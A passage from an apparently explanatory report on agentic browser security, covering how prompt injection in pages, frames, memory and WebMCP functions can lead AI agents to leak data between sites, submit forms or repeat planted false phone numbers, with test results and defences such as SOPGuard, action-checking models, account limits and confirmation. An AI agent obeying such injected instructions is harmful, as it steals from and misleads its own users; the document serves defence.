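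### What one site can reach through the agent

The same-origin policy in browsers stops code from one origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port number) from reading data from another, so a hostile page in one tab cannot read the bank page in the next. An agent can get around this policy because it reads pages as the logged-in user would and can copy what it reads to another site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). One test used a page that embedded a frame from a different site, as pages often do to display advertisements.

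| Browser agent | Read the other site's frame | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

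The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas, where the frame could take data from the surrounding page and the page could take data from the frame. Chrome, Claude and Comet had the access such an attack needs but refused the simple injection the researchers tried. A better injection might succeed, and in all four products the barrier between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

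Actions, as well as data, can cross the barrier between sites. A page could tell the agent to submit a form on another site where the user is logged in. Claude for Chrome carried extra risk because it could also run code inside pages, including in other sites' frames. Several agents also carried information between sites through memory, mixing content from earlier pages into later answers. A false phone number from a fake bank page could therefore reappear when the user asks how to call the bank.

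Isolation would have to restore the barrier between sites for what an agent reads, does and remembers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose using separate agents for separate sites, recording where each piece of information came from, and letting only a real user take sensitive actions. The three safest browsers in their tests were safest largely because they did less. According to the University of Washington, there is no clear way yet to fix the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities.

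### Limits on sites, accounts and machines

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) implements part of this proposal in software called SOPGuard. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and passes that label on to any text the agent writes using what it read. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a site with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user.

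In tests of five browsers, the agent first handled private data on one site and then did an ordinary task on another, sometimes with an injection on the second page. All five browsers leaked data at times, and some leaks happened without an attack. Adding SOPGuard to the open-source browser BrowserOS cut the violation rate to zero. It made tasks 2.07 to 5.79 per cent slower, with no statistically detectable loss of usefulness.

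The researchers do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the count of zero violations does not measure how often people would approve a harmful transfer. Users are also asked to approve harmless transfers, such as when the agent copies an invoice number from an email to a bank. Labels based on origin cannot separate a shop's own text from a review on the same page, a distinction Prismata is designed to make.

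Google announced a different approach for Chrome in December 2025. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. That model does not receive untrusted page content (CyberInsider, *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*), so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

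How well this works depends on how Chrome chooses the relevant sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome does this, or whether a hostile page could influence the choice. The veto might also catch a misplaced click, but only if the checking model is given the identity of the button under the click.

Limits on the account do not depend on any model's judgment. A user could give the agent a separate bank login that can prepare payments but not send them, or one with a daily limit of $2,000. With the daily limit, the agent can lose at most $2,000 a day, whether the cause is a bad click, a late pop-up or a hostile note. The limit also blocks payment of a legitimate $2,500 invoice, and it does not prevent harms other than lost money, such as a leaked document.

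Running an agent on an isolated machine protects the user's other files and programs. If an injected instruction makes the agent delete a folder, only the copy on that machine is lost. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends isolating agents this way and giving them as little access as possible.

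An agent that pays invoices needs a bank login, and that login works just as well from an isolated machine. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four zones where an agent's data can flow: the conversation, the servers that run the model, individual websites, and the wider internet. Isolating the machine does not separate these zones. The user can add protection by logging in only to the sites that the current task needs, but this takes more work before each task.

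### Asking the user to confirm

Products differ in how often they ask for the user's approval. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive operations, while Comet, once started, continued without asking.

Confirmation works only if people notice what they are approving, and the evidence suggests they often do not. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 in which users did not reliably notice or act on warnings, and frequent requests led to careless approval. Those studies covered prompts such as browsers' phishing warnings and Windows permission requests, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. The privacy-policy experiment described earlier is more direct evidence, and nearly all of its participants accepted the malicious policy.

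Asking users to confirm too many actions makes confirmation less effective. Suppose an agent misses 5 per cent of its clicks and one miss in ten does irreversible harm. A user who had to confirm every click would see, on average, 199 harmless requests for each harmful one, and would probably stop reading them long before the harmful one appeared. Asking only before payments, deletions and messages gives the user far fewer requests, each of which deserves attention.

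Researchers at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab have proposed automating some permission decisions with a model that predicts what the user would choose. This could further reduce the number of requests, but the user would no longer check the decisions that are automated.

A confirmation request should name the element that the software finds at the click location just before the click, because the agent's own description would hide a misplaced click. For a bank payment, it would be even better if the bank sent the request and showed the recipient and amount on the user's phone, where neither the page nor the agent can alter them.

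### Functions in place of buttons

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets a site offer an agent functions to call, so the agent does not have to find buttons. Google (2026) describes these functions as structured tools for agents that run in the browser. In mid-2026, Google was offering WebMCP in Chrome as an origin trial, an experiment that sites can sign up for.

A supplier portal might declare a function called "pay invoice" that takes an invoice number. The agent can then pay the March invoice by calling the function with its number, without having to locate a button that may be small or may move when an advertisement loads. The agent can still call the wrong function, such as "pay all", or supply the April invoice's number. But ordinary software can check a function's name and inputs far more easily than a pair of coordinates, so rules about recipients and amounts become practical.

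Prompt injection remains possible when an agent calls functions that a site provides. In June 2026 guidance for agent developers, Google describes two routes. A malicious site can hide instructions in the names or descriptions of its functions, and a function on a legitimate site can return malicious text, for instance when it fetches user comments. On the supplier portal, a function that retrieves the invoice would return the attacker's note along with the amount.

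Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Google's conclusion that the nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Google therefore recommends controls around the model, such as limiting the length of what functions return, restricting contact between sites, and asking the user before acting. Agents should also assume that a function can change something unless the site marks it as read-only. Sites can flag results that include text from outsiders.

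A hostile site can mark its functions falsely, just as it can give a button a false name. WebMCP helps only on sites that adopt it, so on other sites an agent needs the screen or the DOM.

### Which failures each defence covers

The table covers clicks that miss their target, screens that no longer match the screenshot, and injected hostile instructions that the agent follows. Several entries on misses and changed screens are inferences from how the defence works, because most tests measured only injection.

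| Defence | Missed click | Changed screen | Hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | Blocks it if the task does not need the element | Little help | Strong against text the task does not need |
| Masking private content | Can cause more misses | No help | Reduces what can leak |
| Plan written in advance | Helps if the plan checks the result | Helps if the plan checks the result | Stops new steps, but not lookalike targets |
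| Limits on sites | Helps only if the click leads to a forbidden site | Helps only if the click leads to a forbidden site | Contains the attack to permitted sites |
| Limits on accounts | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| Isolated machine | Protects other files, not online accounts | Protects other files, not online accounts | Protects other files, not online accounts |
| Confirmation by the user | Helps if the request names the real element | Helps if software reads the name just before the click | Helps if the user notices |
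| WebMCP | Removes it, but the agent can call the wrong function | Removes moved buttons, but data can still change | No help by itself |
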